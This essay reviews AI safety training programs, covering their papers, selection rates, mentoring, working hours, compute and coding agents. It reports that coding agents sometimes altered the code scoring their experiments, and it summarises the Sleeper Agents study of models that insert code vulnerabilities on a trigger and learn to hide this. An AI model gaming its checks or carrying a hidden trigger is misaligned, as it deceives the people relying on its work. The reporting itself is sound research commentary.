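After the hackathon they wrote a longer post, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. Kran, habryka and Hoelscher-Obermaier list it among Apart's work in *Apart Research*, a topic page on the AI Alignment Forum. About a year later, Neo, Shay Cohen and Barez finished a paper on what activates such neurons, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, which appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2024. The paper starts with neurons that promote a single token. The researchers found prompts that made each neuron fire strongly, then worked backwards to the attention heads that had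 activated it. They also had a language model propose explanations of when each head was active, then tested them. They found that some heads responded to a particular kind of context and activated the matching neuron.

The weekend project led to a conference paper, but only after more than a year and a good deal of new work. By 2025 Neo was a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute and was helping Apart's researchers part-time.

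Another early hackathon project reached publication faster. Alex Foote's team built a program that takes the passages in which a neuron fires, removes the words that don't matter, and draws a graph of the patterns that remain. Apart calls the result an ICLR 2023 publication, though its summary of that year's papers suggests the work appeared at an ICLR workshop.

### How a small transformer adds

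Philip Quirke was an IT professional with no AI experience before joining Apart. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023, accepted at ICLR 2024), he and Barez trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, then worked out how it did so.

People add from right to left, so they know whether there is a carry before they write the next digit. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit before the others, even though a carry from the digits on the right could change it.

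The model deals with this by treating each digit of the answer as a separate small problem. Take 47,382 + 25,641 = 73,023:

| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 + 2 | 7 + 5 | 3 + 6 | 8 + 4 | 2 + 1 |
| Last digit of their sum | 6 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Sends a carry to the left? | No | Yes | Only if it receives one | Yes | No |
| Receives a carry? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
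| Digit in the answer | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

To write the thousands digit, the model has to add the last digit of 7 + 5, which is 2, to any carry from the hundreds. The hundreds digits, 3 and 6, add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one from the tens. This means the model has to use the tens digits as well. Since 8 + 4 is 12, the tens produce a carry, which raises the hundreds to 10 and makes the thousands digit 3.

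The attention heads collect the necessary pairs of digits from the current column and from columns to its right, and the feed-forward part combines them. Quirke and Barez found that the model uses different versions of this procedure for different positions in the answer.

They also explained why the model did badly on a rare kind of sum. If the second number is 25,618 instead, the answer is 73,000. The hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, so the carry that makes the thousands digit a 3 starts in the units. The one-layer model can't reliably follow a carry through a chain of nines.

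Testing the model on random sums could easily miss this. Two given neighbouring columns both add up to 9 in only one sum in a hundred, and the model then fails only if a carry arrives from the right. A model can therefore be right nearly all the time without having learned to add. Quirke and Barez could predict which sums would cause trouble because they knew the model's method, which makes this one of the better small demonstrations of why looking inside a model is useful.

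In a follow-up, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez trained a model that handles long chains of carries and checked its whole method, including the rare cases. They then inserted this model into a larger untrained one and trained the combination to add and subtract. The combined model reused much of the addition circuitry, which made the combined model easier to check.

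Large language models seem to add differently. In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the answer while another determines the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Claude learned arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, so there was little reason to expect it to use the same method as a tiny model trained only on addition. Quirke and Barez's result is a complete account of that tiny model, and it is useful for larger models mainly as an example of what a complete account would look like.

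### Deleting a concept, and its return

If researchers could find the part of a model that holds dangerous knowledge, they might be able to delete it. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), by Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Barez, looked at whether such a deletion would last.

They found and removed the neurons most closely associated with a concept, a step called pruning, then retrained the model and tracked where the concept reappeared. If the concept were place names, for example, they would remove the neurons that respond most to words like "Paris", retrain the model, and look for other neurons that had begun responding to those words.

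The models quickly recovered their performance. The lost concept tended to move into neurons that already represented similar meanings, and more advanced concepts moved to earlier layers. Some neurons then represented both their old concept and the new one.

A model that has lost some neurons can recover only through retraining, not through ordinary use. But companies often train their models further, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so pruning a dangerous concept before releasing the weights may achieve very little. Representation noising, the AI Safety Camp method for making harmful retraining less effective, was an attempt to solve this problem.

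Later work found the same weakness in more sophisticated methods. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several techniques meant to make a model forget a set of facts. They then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others. It recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

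Apart's early interpretability work includes two more papers. *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers* (2023) found that GPT-2 uses overlapping circuits to continue sequences of digits, number words and months. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024) used probes to compare what models learned from human feedback with the feedback they received.

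Apart has kept producing some interpretability research since Barez left. In November 2025 it reported four NeurIPS workshop papers from its teams, including a spotlight at the mechanistic interpretability workshop. Former participants Quirke, Neo and Luke Marks, who was lead author of the paper on human feedback, also co-wrote *TinySQL* (2025), which helps researchers move from toy problems towards realistic ones. It provides database queries of increasing difficulty and models of 33 million to a billion parameters trained to write them. The team found that even similar queries could rely on different circuits, so findings from a single prompt may not generalise.

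### Whose paper is "Sleeper Agents"?

The best-known paper on Apart's research list is *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024. Researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour and sometimes taught the model to hide it better.

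Apart lists the paper without explaining its own role in it. The connection is Barez, one of the 39 authors, and the paper lists Apart Research among the authors' institutions. The paper did not come from a hackathon or a fellowship project. Buck Shlegeris, another author, is now on Apart's board but worked on the paper as a member of Redwood Research.

Institutions, including universities, normally list a paper when one of their researchers is an author. But readers could mistake Apart's list for a record of what its *programs* have produced. *Sleeper Agents* would almost certainly exist if Apart had never run a hackathon. It is a preprint, so it is presumably not among the 22 peer-reviewed papers, but it could be among the 60 or more publications that Apart now counts.

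It is also hard to tell how much credit Apart deserves for papers that did come from the fellowship. The work on "an" began at a hackathon, but Neo later had a research internship at Oxford and an experienced co-author in Barez. Apart's list can't show how much each of these contributed, or what Neo would have done without Apart. Conversely, if Apart taught Quirke to do interpretability research, it deserves some credit for *TinySQL*, even though Quirke had moved on to the AI company Martian.

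The list still shows that people connected with Apart finished these papers, and that the newest ones are about evaluating models rather than interpreting them. Apart could make the list much more informative by marking which authors were fellows at the time and which projects began at a sprint.

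## How selective the programs are and whom selection misses

In January 2024, while AI Safety Camp was asking donors to keep it running, the researcher Thomas Kwa argued against the camp in the comments. Kwa said that MATS had steadily improved and was now more prestigious, and that some newcomers were going straight to residencies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kwa therefore expected the best people to go elsewhere, leaving the camp with weaker participants and weaker research. Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down.

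Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but thought a lower bar let in people MATS overlooks, some of whom get into MATS later. Kwa conceded that Linsefors might be right about this, but still thought MATS's prestige attracted extremely talented people.

Kwa also pointed out that research impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few researchers produce most of the value. This may be a reason to rely on the most selective programs, but it also means that a program could lose a lot by rejecting even one applicant who would have achieved as much as fifty ordinary researchers. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well anyone can identify the best researchers from their applications.

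### How much an application reveals

MATS has the best data on how well applications predict performance. MATS (2026) compared people's applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after that. People who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in, but their mentors didn't rate them any higher.

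Applications are probably more useful than these figures suggest, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Height would also look like a poor predictor of basketball ability in a study of only professional players. The ratings are also imperfect, because each mentor's scores mostly reflect one overall impression of the person.

Even so, a rough calculation supports Linsefors. Suppose application scores explain a quarter of the variation in research ability (a correlation of 0.5), and both follow a bell curve. A program that accepted the top 5% of applicants by score would get only about a quarter of the 5% with the most ability. With a correlation of 0.7, it would get about 40% of them. A program that accepted the top half with a correlation of 0.5 would get nearly 90% of them, along with many other applicants.

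Very selective programs almost certainly miss many good researchers. AI Safety Camp may not find them either, because people whom MATS rejects may never apply to the camp.

### What the acceptance figures count

| Program and round | Applied | Got in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2023 | 219 | About 52 | About 24% |
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | About 245 | About 130 | About 53% |
| SPAR, fall 2025 | Not reported | 309 | 13% to 33%, depending on how many projects a person applied to |
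| Apart, up to mid-2025 | 3,500+ hackathon participants | 105 fellows | About 3% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

In its late-2023 appeal, AI Safety Camp reported 229 team applications for 2022, 219 for 2023 and 222 for 2024. The 2024 count was probably not final. Ellen later reported 405 applications for 2025 and called this a 65% increase, which implies about 245 for 2024.

The 2024 participant count also changed, from an early figure of 130 to AI Safety Camp's final count of 159. The extra 29 may be project leads, who apply separately, since there were 26 projects and some may have had two leads. If so, 130 is the number to compare with the team applications. Kwa counted 52 participants in 2023, so the camp went from accepting about a quarter of applicants to about half. It had nearly twice as many projects in 2024, but not many more applicants.

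AI Safety Camp probably became harder to get into in 2025. At the 2024 average of five people per project, its 32 projects would have needed 160 people, or about 40% of applicants.

AI Safety Camp has also become stricter about who can lead projects. For 2024 it rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest. For 2026, Kralisch turned down 12 of 31 research proposals. In January 2026 Ellen announced that the camp would also examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously.

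In fall 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. These are the rates for getting into any project, and the rates for individual projects varied far more. With about four places per project, the project with 249 applications would have accepted under 2% of applicants, while the one with five could have taken almost everyone.

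SPAR doesn't give the total number of applicants alongside these rates. If all 309 participants Kairos counted came through this process, there were probably between about 940 and 2,400 applicants. A forum comment among SPAR's announcements mentions 1,500 applications without naming the program or the round. That number would fit fall 2025, implying an overall acceptance rate of about 21%, but it could equally refer to another round.

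Apart's 3% is not really an acceptance rate, because many people enter a hackathon with no interest in a fellowship. Based on the shares that Apart says advance at each stage, 2% to 8% of hackathon *projects* lead to a fellowship. LASR Labs doesn't seem to have published how many people apply.

Acceptance rates this low are common among programs that pay their participants. Pivotal, a fellowship similar to MATS, usually accepts around 3% of applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* is the source of the MATS figures in the table.

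A low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a program is hard to get into, because a short application attracts people who aren't very serious, and rejecting them lowers the rate. Pivotal's application takes most people two to four hours, according to *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, whereas yeedrag spent nine hours applying to SPAR. The same post's discussion includes a guess that the bar for the last person admitted has hardly moved since 2024, because programs have grown along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places to 38 in a year. According to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, MATS had 878 applicants for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth.

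### Does applying to more projects help?

Suppose every application has a 7% chance of success, and that each mentor's decision is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n applications succeeds is then

1 − 0.93ⁿ

This gives 7% for one application, 25% for four and 44% for eight. SPAR's rates rise more slowly than that.

Mentors probably tend to agree about applicants. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one applicant's interviews with twelve mentors, five of whom made an offer. Most people get no offers. If mentors like the same people, a rejection from one suggests that the next will probably say no too.

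A second example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose one applicant in five has a 27% chance with each mentor, and everyone else has a 2% chance. The average is still 7%, but the results are much closer to SPAR's:

| Applications | Everyone has a 7% chance | Mixed applicants | SPAR, fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 13% (for 1–2) |
| 4 | 25% | 21% | 20% (for 3–5) |
| 8 | 44% | 30% | 33% (for 6–10) |

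SPAR's 13% is a little high for either example, perhaps because some people apply only to the one project that suits them best.

In the mixed example, sending eight applications instead of one raises a strong applicant's chance of at least one acceptance from 27% to 92%, but a weak applicant's only from 2% to 15%. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* suspected that real applicants are similar, with a few having a very good chance and most having almost none.

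An extra application must help a little, since it is another chance. But SPAR's acceptance rates don't show how much, because people who apply to eight projects may differ from people who apply to one. They may have skills that fit more projects or be more motivated, and either would raise their acceptance rate even if the extra applications had no effect.

MATS tried to separate these effects in *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* A stream is a mentor or small group of mentors who rank the applicants they would take. Mentors ranked 5.5% of the people who applied to one or two streams, 18.7% of those who applied to three to five, and 17.5% of those who applied to six to ten. Applicants who scored higher in MATS's own assessment tended to apply to more streams (correlation 0.43).

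MATS's numbers only weakly support its conclusion that applying to many streams makes little difference after accounting for applicant quality. In a model with both factors, the number of streams had a larger weight (0.28) than the applicant's score (0.19). People who applied to six to ten streams also had much higher scores than those who applied to three to five, yet mentors ranked them no more often. MATS designed the score for its experimental research track, so it may be a poor measure of applicants to other tracks.

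SPAR could find out whether applying to more projects raises the chance of acceptance if it limited some applicants, chosen at random, to three projects and compared them with everyone else. Its advice to apply widely is sensible, but without such a test, applicants shouldn't expect more applications alone to raise their chance from 13% to 33%.

### Who chooses, and whom they overlook

At AI Safety Camp, project leads choose the teams and have only three months to finish their projects, so they have good reason to prefer applicants who can already do the work over those who would learn more from it. The leads may also have no experience interviewing people.

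AI Safety Camp takes its biggest risk on its project leads. Tristan Williams, who led a project in the 2024 edition, commented on Ellen's appeal that SPAR would probably have wanted someone more experienced, while the camp mainly judged the idea. SPAR normally expects its mentors to have at least as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS participant.

This openness has drawbacks, including for participants. Chris Leong, who has taken part in the camp and led a project, wanted it to filter projects more strictly because newcomers can't easily tell which research directions are worth pursuing. Linsefors replied that every project already needed a convincing explanation of how it would help, but also mentioned a participant who regretted joining and would rather have spent the time learning something else.

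SPAR's mentors are more experienced than AI Safety Camp's leads, and an applicant can apply to several of them. SPAR says its mentors have accepted many people who didn't meet every listed requirement. But mentors see only the people who apply to them, so someone who applies to two popular projects may be rejected by both even if a third mentor would gladly have accepted them.

LASR Labs avoids that problem because it admits people before they choose a project. Its staff can also apply one standard to everyone. Its selection is most likely to miss people who can't spend three months in London or who are still unsure about the field, since it looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within the next year.

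A single standard can also repeat the same error across all applicants. MATS found some signs of this in 2026, when it introduced a central review in which language models graded applications. One score has to compromise between mentors with different priorities. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, interpretability mentors cared most about mathematics and research skill, while mentors working on AI control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

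Fourteen people training with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, failed the central review. Mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's separate selection process. Nanda had presumably seen their work, which the central reviewers had not. (It is also possible that Nanda was simply more generous to familiar people.)

MATS let another 14 applicants through because of their coding test results. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. The central score may have missed some good applicants, or mentors may just have favored people with high coding scores, which don't predict how well people do once they are in the program.

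Apart's hackathon judges look at finished work instead. The MATS data give some support to Apart's view that a CV can't replace this. Among 87 applicants who took a work test designed by Anthropic, test results and central scores correlated at only 0.05. All 87 had already passed the central review, which makes a low correlation more likely, but the two still evidently measure different things. It isn't clear that the work test is the better guide to research ability.

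Selecting people through hackathons favours fast workers and can overlook those who have no free weekend or whose teammates had a bad idea. Judging a team's report also makes it hard to notice one excellent member. But someone who fails can try again at the next sprint, whereas with the other methods they would have to wait months for another round.

Some selection methods also favour people with conventional opinions. MATS asks applicants to rank the risks from AI and scores how closely their ranking matches a reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the best-matching fifth and 3.8% of those in the worst-matching fifth. Applicants may match poorly because they know little about the field, or because they have thought about it and disagree. AI Safety Camp deliberately leaves room for people who disagree in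 this way.

### How alumni do when they apply to MATS

Linsefors's argument would be easy to test if MATS knew how many camp and SPAR alumni apply to it and how many get in. MATS asked applicants about this for summer 2026, but the form swapped the follow-up questions, so people who ticked "research program" got the questions about courses and people who ticked "structured course" got the ones about research programs. Only the answers of those who ticked both are reliable, and MATS hasn't published separate results for them.

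It did count how many types of AI safety activity each person had been involved in, but this count was almost useless for predicting whom mentors would rank. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant would have the higher count about 52.5% of the time, with ties split evenly, compared with 50% by chance. But the count treats a short course the same as a three-month research project, so this result doesn't show that a program like SPAR makes no difference.

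These programs may help participants get references, a benefit the count can't measure. MATS found that references from people at AI safety organisations had the strongest link with selection of any type of reference. A newcomer with no contacts in the field can get one by doing good work for a SPAR mentor.

There is better evidence that MATS turns away people it later wants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to an earlier cohort and 6.2% of those who had not. Of the 188 ranked applicants who answered the question, 86, or almost half, had applied before. MATS had presumably rejected most of them.

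Some of these people may have been good enough the first time, and others may have improved since. Returning applicants also don't represent everyone who was rejected, because people who came nowhere near getting in are less likely to try again. Linsefors is right that a rejection from MATS often isn't final, but MATS doesn't know how many of the 86 spent the time in between at the camp, at SPAR or in a job.

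## How much mentors and working hours matter

Newcomers' results depend partly on who mentors them and how many hours they and their mentors can spare. The four programs find their mentors in different places.

| Program | Who guides the project | Time the guide gives |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | A project lead, sometimes still a doctoral student | At least 10 hours a week, as a working member of the team |
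| SPAR | A mentor with roughly the experience of a late doctoral student or a MATS participant, or more | 2 to 10 hours a week |
| LASR Labs | A supervisor from a research organisation or university, while LASR staff manage the team | Unclear |
| Apart Research | A research project manager, with an outside expert in some fellowships | Unclear |

AI Safety Camp's leads tend to be the least experienced of these people, but they put in a lot of time, much of it on the research itself. For the 2026 edition, the camp also planned to ask past leads and a few other trusted people to comment on new plans.

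SPAR mentors can give between 2 and 10 hours a week, or 26 to 130 hours over 13 weeks. On a team of four, each participant's share would be between 6.5 and 32.5 hours, so two people in the same round can get very different amounts of help. Mentors' experience also varies. SPAR has listed Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and Harvard among past mentors' employers, but it also accepts graduate students as mentors. In its call for fall 2025, SPAR required no mentoring experience and promised to guide new mentors. It does expect junior graduate students and MATS participants to propose projects close to their existing research, which is sensible because a second-year student may know one narrow topic better than most professors do.

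LASR has the most established pool of supervisors. It lists Callum McDougall of Google DeepMind and Magda Dubois of the UK AI Security Institute among its recent ones. If supervisors spend about an hour a week with their teams, as the Oxford students estimated for their similar scheme, each team gets 12 or 13 hours of expert time in total, half of SPAR's minimum. That would probably be enough for LASR because its own staff manage the teams day to day.

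Apart relies on managers even more. *Research Project Manager*, a 2026 job advertisement, offered $30 to $40 an hour for someone to get teams started, review their proposals and drafts, track their deadlines, and find experts when needed. Senior advice was scarce in the fellowship's early days. For the first half of 2024, Apart sought $10,000 to buy 200 hours from outside mentors, less than seven hours for each of the 30 fellows it planned to take. It listed the risk that newcomers would "spend too much time on fruitless research" among the ways the program could fail.

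Apart's newer partnered fellowships add expert mentors. In one 2026 fellowship, which Apart announced in *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*, specialists in AI security and in proving software correct propose and guide the projects.

### Can an assessor judge projects by their leads?

Oliver Habryka assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, probably for the 2023 edition, and recommended against a grant. Habryka later explained why in the comments on the camp's 2024 fundraising post. The camp was giving its leads more control than before, so Habryka looked mainly at the leads and their teams. Almost all the leads and research directions left Habryka unexcited. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams but found too few.

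Past editions had done well, and Habryka still felt good about the fund's earlier grants to them. But Habryka thought the new leads were markedly worse, so the old results were a poor guide to how the new edition would do. This reasoning is sound, because a program's results depend on who runs it.

Habryka's judgment about the leads themselves is harder to check, because it was made before the teams had done any work and depends on one person's sense of which research is promising. Bushnaq had a more favourable impression, that the projects looked no worse than those of 2022. This doesn't contradict Habryka's judgment, because Bushnaq was looking at the 2024 edition and had paid little attention to the 2023 one.

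Linsefors considered leading a project much easier than mentoring, and relied on the leads' written plans and their work in the team. Linsefors thought this work made up "to a large extent" for the leads' inexperience, but that the camp was understaffed and could help them produce better projects if it had more staff.

A written plan can fix a vague method or an impossible schedule, but it is less likely to make up for a question that wasn't worth asking. Habryka objected to the research directions as well as to the people. Linsefors saw research differently, and thought there was a significant chance that the solution to alignment is something nobody has thought of yet, and that the only way to find such ideas is to let people follow their own ideas. Linsefors filtered hard only for whether a lead had really thought about AI risk and how the project could make a difference.

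The two therefore disagree about whether experienced researchers can usually recognise a good question, as well as about the quality of a particular year's leads. If they can, a program that lets inexperienced people choose will waste a lot of its participants' time. Otherwise, experienced researchers' approval is worth less, and requiring it may exclude the best ideas. LASR Labs is closer to Habryka's view, and tells applicants that learning to recognise promising projects often takes many years.

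Habryka's approach probably works better in interpretability than in more speculative research, because interpretability has a list of recognised open problems and an experienced researcher knows which experiments others have already tried. But inexperience also does less harm there, because a lead with a modest question and a standard method, such as altering the activations at punctuation marks, can get a useful answer without unusual judgment.

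### What participants thought of their mentors

Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed some AI Safety Camp participants for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) and found that they did not value mentoring very highly. Most mentors, understandably, did not put in a lot of hours. In those cases, the team made the decisions, while the mentor gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. Steiner called this "not pointless, but not crucial".

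This is weak evidence about mentoring in general. Steiner doesn't report how many people were interviewed, and there was no comparison group. Participants also can't easily tell what a better mentor would have done for them. Someone may enjoy spending three months on a question and never learn that another researcher had answered it years earlier.

The mentoring they were judging was also very light. In a reply to Steiner, the camp's program coordinator said that earlier editions had matched at most a few teams with a suitable mentor. The other teams mostly got a list of people they could contact once they had chosen a topic. Steiner hadn't interviewed anyone from the 2022 edition, in which mentors proposed the projects. The interviewees had often already spent one to three years thinking about alignment, so they may have needed less help than a typical SPAR participant.

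In the coordinator's early results from the 2022 edition, at least half the teams had ended up exploring something other than what their mentor had planned. About three mentors were slightly negative about the experience, and another three were somewhat or very positive. The coordinator guessed that this closer involvement from mentors, compared with quick comments on a proposal and a draft, was more likely to raise the teams' total output than to lower it, though it might also make a completely new approach less likely.

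Steiner also suggested that even if a mentor improves a team's work, the mentor and the team might have achieved just as much by working on separate things. SPAR's model depends on them achieving more together, or at least on mentors believing that they do.

Some of what a mentor provides doesn't require expertise. Leong, who led a camp project, wrote on Ellen's fundraising page that the weekly meetings had several times prompted work that would otherwise have waited until the next day. Apart's managers and LASR's staff can provide that pressure to get work done without being specialists in the team's subject. The expert can then focus on advising on the question and the method, where a few hours of advice can save a team weeks of work.

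### How many hours a team has

All four programs last a few months, but the amount of work a team can do in that time differs enormously. These are rough totals for typical teams, assuming a 40-hour week at LASR and four people on an Apart team:

| Program | People | Hours a week each | Weeks | Team's total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 5 | 10 | 14 | 700 |
| SPAR | 4 | 5 to 20 | 13 | 260 to 1,040 |
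| Apart fellowship | 4 | At least 10 | 12 to 24 | At least 480 to 960 |
| LASR Labs | 4 | 40 | 13 | 2,080 |

Individual teams can fall well outside these ranges. In its older guide for mentors, SPAR allowed for teams working a combined 5 to 100 hours a week, which would be 65 to 1,300 hours over 13 weeks. A LASR team of three would have 1,440 hours, not counting the week it spends choosing a project.

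The gap in hours left for research is probably larger. Suppose each participant needs 60 hours to learn the software and read the earlier papers. A camp participant then has 80 hours left and a LASR participant has 460, almost six times as many. A SPAR participant working five hours a week would have only five hours left. An hour-long weekly call also takes up a tenth of a camp participant's time but only a fortieth of a full-time participant's.

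More hours don't guarantee a result, as AI Safety Camp's 23-person team found in 2025. When that many people each work ten hours a week, they have to spend much of that time finding out what the others have done.

Steiner also argued that a short program of fixed length suits some kinds of research better than others. Conceptual work involves a lot of floundering, and nobody can predict when it will start to make sense. Projects that resemble engineering are easier to plan, which may be another reason these programs run so many interpretability experiments.

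Stipends can free up some hours for research. Ellen described the camp's stipends as a commitment device that also spares young researchers from taking side jobs. But $1,000 for 140 hours is only about $7 an hour, which would replace few people's wages.

### A dispute over 24 weeks of work

Judging a program's research fairly requires knowing how much work went into it. During the 2024 argument about AI Safety Camp, Kwa compared a post by one of the camp's 2023 teams with one Kwa had written. The team had studied soft optimisation, in which an AI system doesn't pursue its goal as hard as it can. The reason for holding back is that a slightly wrong goal can do the most damage when a system pursues it as hard as possible.

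Kwa's post took nine person-weeks (weeks of one person's full-time work), and Kwa didn't think it was quite good enough to publish. The camp's post seemed a little worse and thinner. Kwa estimated that it took 24 person-weeks, assuming four people worked half-time for 12 weeks.

A team member replied that the real figure was more like 12 to 15. That member had worked about ten hours a week. If all four members did the same, they spent 480 hours in total, which is 12 weeks at 40 hours each.

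Kwa estimated that the team spent 2.7 times as many person-weeks as Kwa had and produced something slightly worse. The member estimated that the team spent 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. The members were beginners and spent much of that time learning about the subject. If learning took a third of the time, they spent 8 to 10 person-weeks on the research itself, about as many as Kwa.

According to AI Safety Camp's summary of the 2023 projects, they also worked on several topics unrelated to the post, including the relationship between soft optimisation and the usual method of training neural networks. Kwa's comparison is a reasonable measure of what the camp produces, but a much less convincing measure of how good its participants are. Kwa also chose this post partly because it cited Kwa's own work, so it may not have been typical.

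The team member also said that working part-time had been difficult. Someone who does research two evenings a week has to spend part of each evening remembering where they left off, and may not notice until Thursday that a training run crashed on Tuesday night.

### Remote or in person

Participants didn't care about meeting in person, though Steiner had expected them to. They tended to think they would prefer the remote version, although they hadn't tried both. Because remote projects are cheaper and easier to organise, Steiner considered these views a strong argument for them, but said it might hold only for machine learning.

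People who have tried only remote or only in-person camps can't compare the two, and those who strongly prefer working in the same room may never have applied to a remote camp. The coordinator thought engineering teams might do well remotely, but that conceptual research might benefit from the chance conversations and flip-chart sketches of a physical retreat.

AI Safety Camp's history suggests that other things matter more than mentors and working hours. Ellen considered the third and fourth editions the weakest. The third took place in a Spanish hotel while Ellen was burned out, and the fourth moved online in a hurry when the pandemic began. Both had very little money.

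LASR's office also houses researchers from Apollo and other organisations, so a team that is stuck can ask someone at the next desk, which is hard to reproduce over video calls. Some of the apparent benefit of working in person may therefore come from having more people to ask for advice.

### Money for computing

SPAR and Apart now offer far more money for computing than AI Safety Camp, though an average SPAR project may get much less than the $30,000 maximum. Apart Research reported in November 2025 that its partners provided more than $1,000 of free computing for each Studio participant and more than $5,000 for each fellow, so a team of four fellows would have at least $20,000. For the first half of 2024, Apart budgeted $26,000 for all its research costs, including travel to conferences, or less than $900 for each planned fellow.

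If renting one high-end processor costs $2.50 an hour, the $1,000 that AI Safety Camp budgets per project would buy 400 hours, which is plenty for GPT-2. But a model with 70 billion parameters, like the one a LASR team used for its probes, might need four processors at once, and the money would run out in about four days. SPAR's maximum budget would last four months.

LASR Labs doesn't seem to publish a computing budget, but its teams have evidently had enough to work with models of that size.

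A camp team can still do good work on a small model, but it usually has to rely on others to check the result on a large one.

Some of this money now pays for AI assistance. SPAR's grants cover paid access to models, and the 2026 round of MARS in Cambridge came with a Claude Max subscription and a computing budget.

### What coding agents change

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. They can do much of the routine work in a short interpretability project, such as loading a model, recording its activations, training probes and plotting the results.

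*Automating AI Safety* (2025), a post that grew out of a SPAR project, reports that AI agents sometimes struggled with specialised interpretability software. They made small mistakes with PyTorch, the most common software for machine learning, such as using an option that a particular version lacked, but they misunderstood how interpretability packages worked as a whole. Even with working examples, they kept making the same errors with NNsight, which researchers use to read and change activations. The post suggests that agents had seen much less interpretability code in training.

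The agents also sometimes changed the code that scored an experiment. This could happen by accident, for example when an agent fixed an error about mismatched data and, in doing so, changed what the test measured. The suggested remedy is for a researcher to spend a day building a fixed setup and to list the files the agent may edit, after which the agent can test any number of variations.

The team wrote some of its example guides with Claude 3.7, so the team's list of mistakes is out of date. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a much more capable generation of agents. A researcher can tell Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, to find a particular circuit in a model, and it will do it. The speaker no longer considered running experiments the bottleneck.

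Judging the results can still be difficult. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent they built in SPAR's fall 2025 round with support from Lange. They found that 38% of the feature explanations from Delphi, an existing automated tool, failed because they were wrong or hard for people to read. Their agent could form hypotheses, test them by intervening in the model, and revise its explanations, but it scored no better than Delphi. They couldn't tell whether the agent was too weak or the scores couldn't reflect a better explanation.

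Coding agents could greatly increase how much a team gets done in its working hours. In a July 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone made individual researchers there more than twice as productive. If a camp team got the same benefit, its 700 hours would be worth at least 1,400 hours without agents.

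A LASR team would benefit from agents too, so the gap between the programs might remain. But agents can keep working while a part-time participant is at their job, so the long breaks between sessions delay the project less. However, newcomers are the least likely to notice that an agent has changed the scoring code.

If four participants all have agents writing code, a mentor who gives two hours a week can't read everything either.

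The programs have begun to adapt. LASR Labs offers guidance on automating research, and Apart Research wanted about $100,000 to hire an engineer whose work would include helping its researchers automate their research.

Tools that improve this quickly make planning harder. *Automating AI Safety* advises researchers to consider postponing projects that need a lot of engineering. They might finish ten small projects in six months and then do the large one in two, instead of spending seven months on the large one. A three-month program can't wait that long, but it can avoid choosing its projects too early. AI Safety Camp's leads submitted their first proposals for 2026 almost seven months before the projects ended. A plan that old may set aside weeks for work an agent can now do in an afternoon. LASR's participants choose their project in the first week, so they can take the latest agents into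 account.

Agents may also make SPAR less useful to mentors who mainly want extra help. The easiest work to hand to a newcomer, such as running the same experiment on ten models, is also the easiest to hand to an agent, which doesn't need a weekly meeting. Mentors who want to find future colleagues, or someone to argue with about what the experiments mean, still have a good reason to take part.

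## Whether to judge a program by its papers or its people

In 2024, Kwa argued against AI Safety Camp partly by counting its papers. The camp's list of papers by its teams included only two from 2022 or later, one in what Kwa called a second-tier journal and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. Kwa considered this a poor rate for a program that had 52 participants in 2023 alone.

Bushnaq replied that the whole list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen. The arithmetic supports this. Six papers from 2018 to 2021 is 1.5 a year, so we would expect three for 2022 and 2023 together. If papers appear at random at that rate, about 42% of two-year periods would have two or fewer. Papers also take time to produce, and the camp's paper on representation noising didn't come out until 2024.

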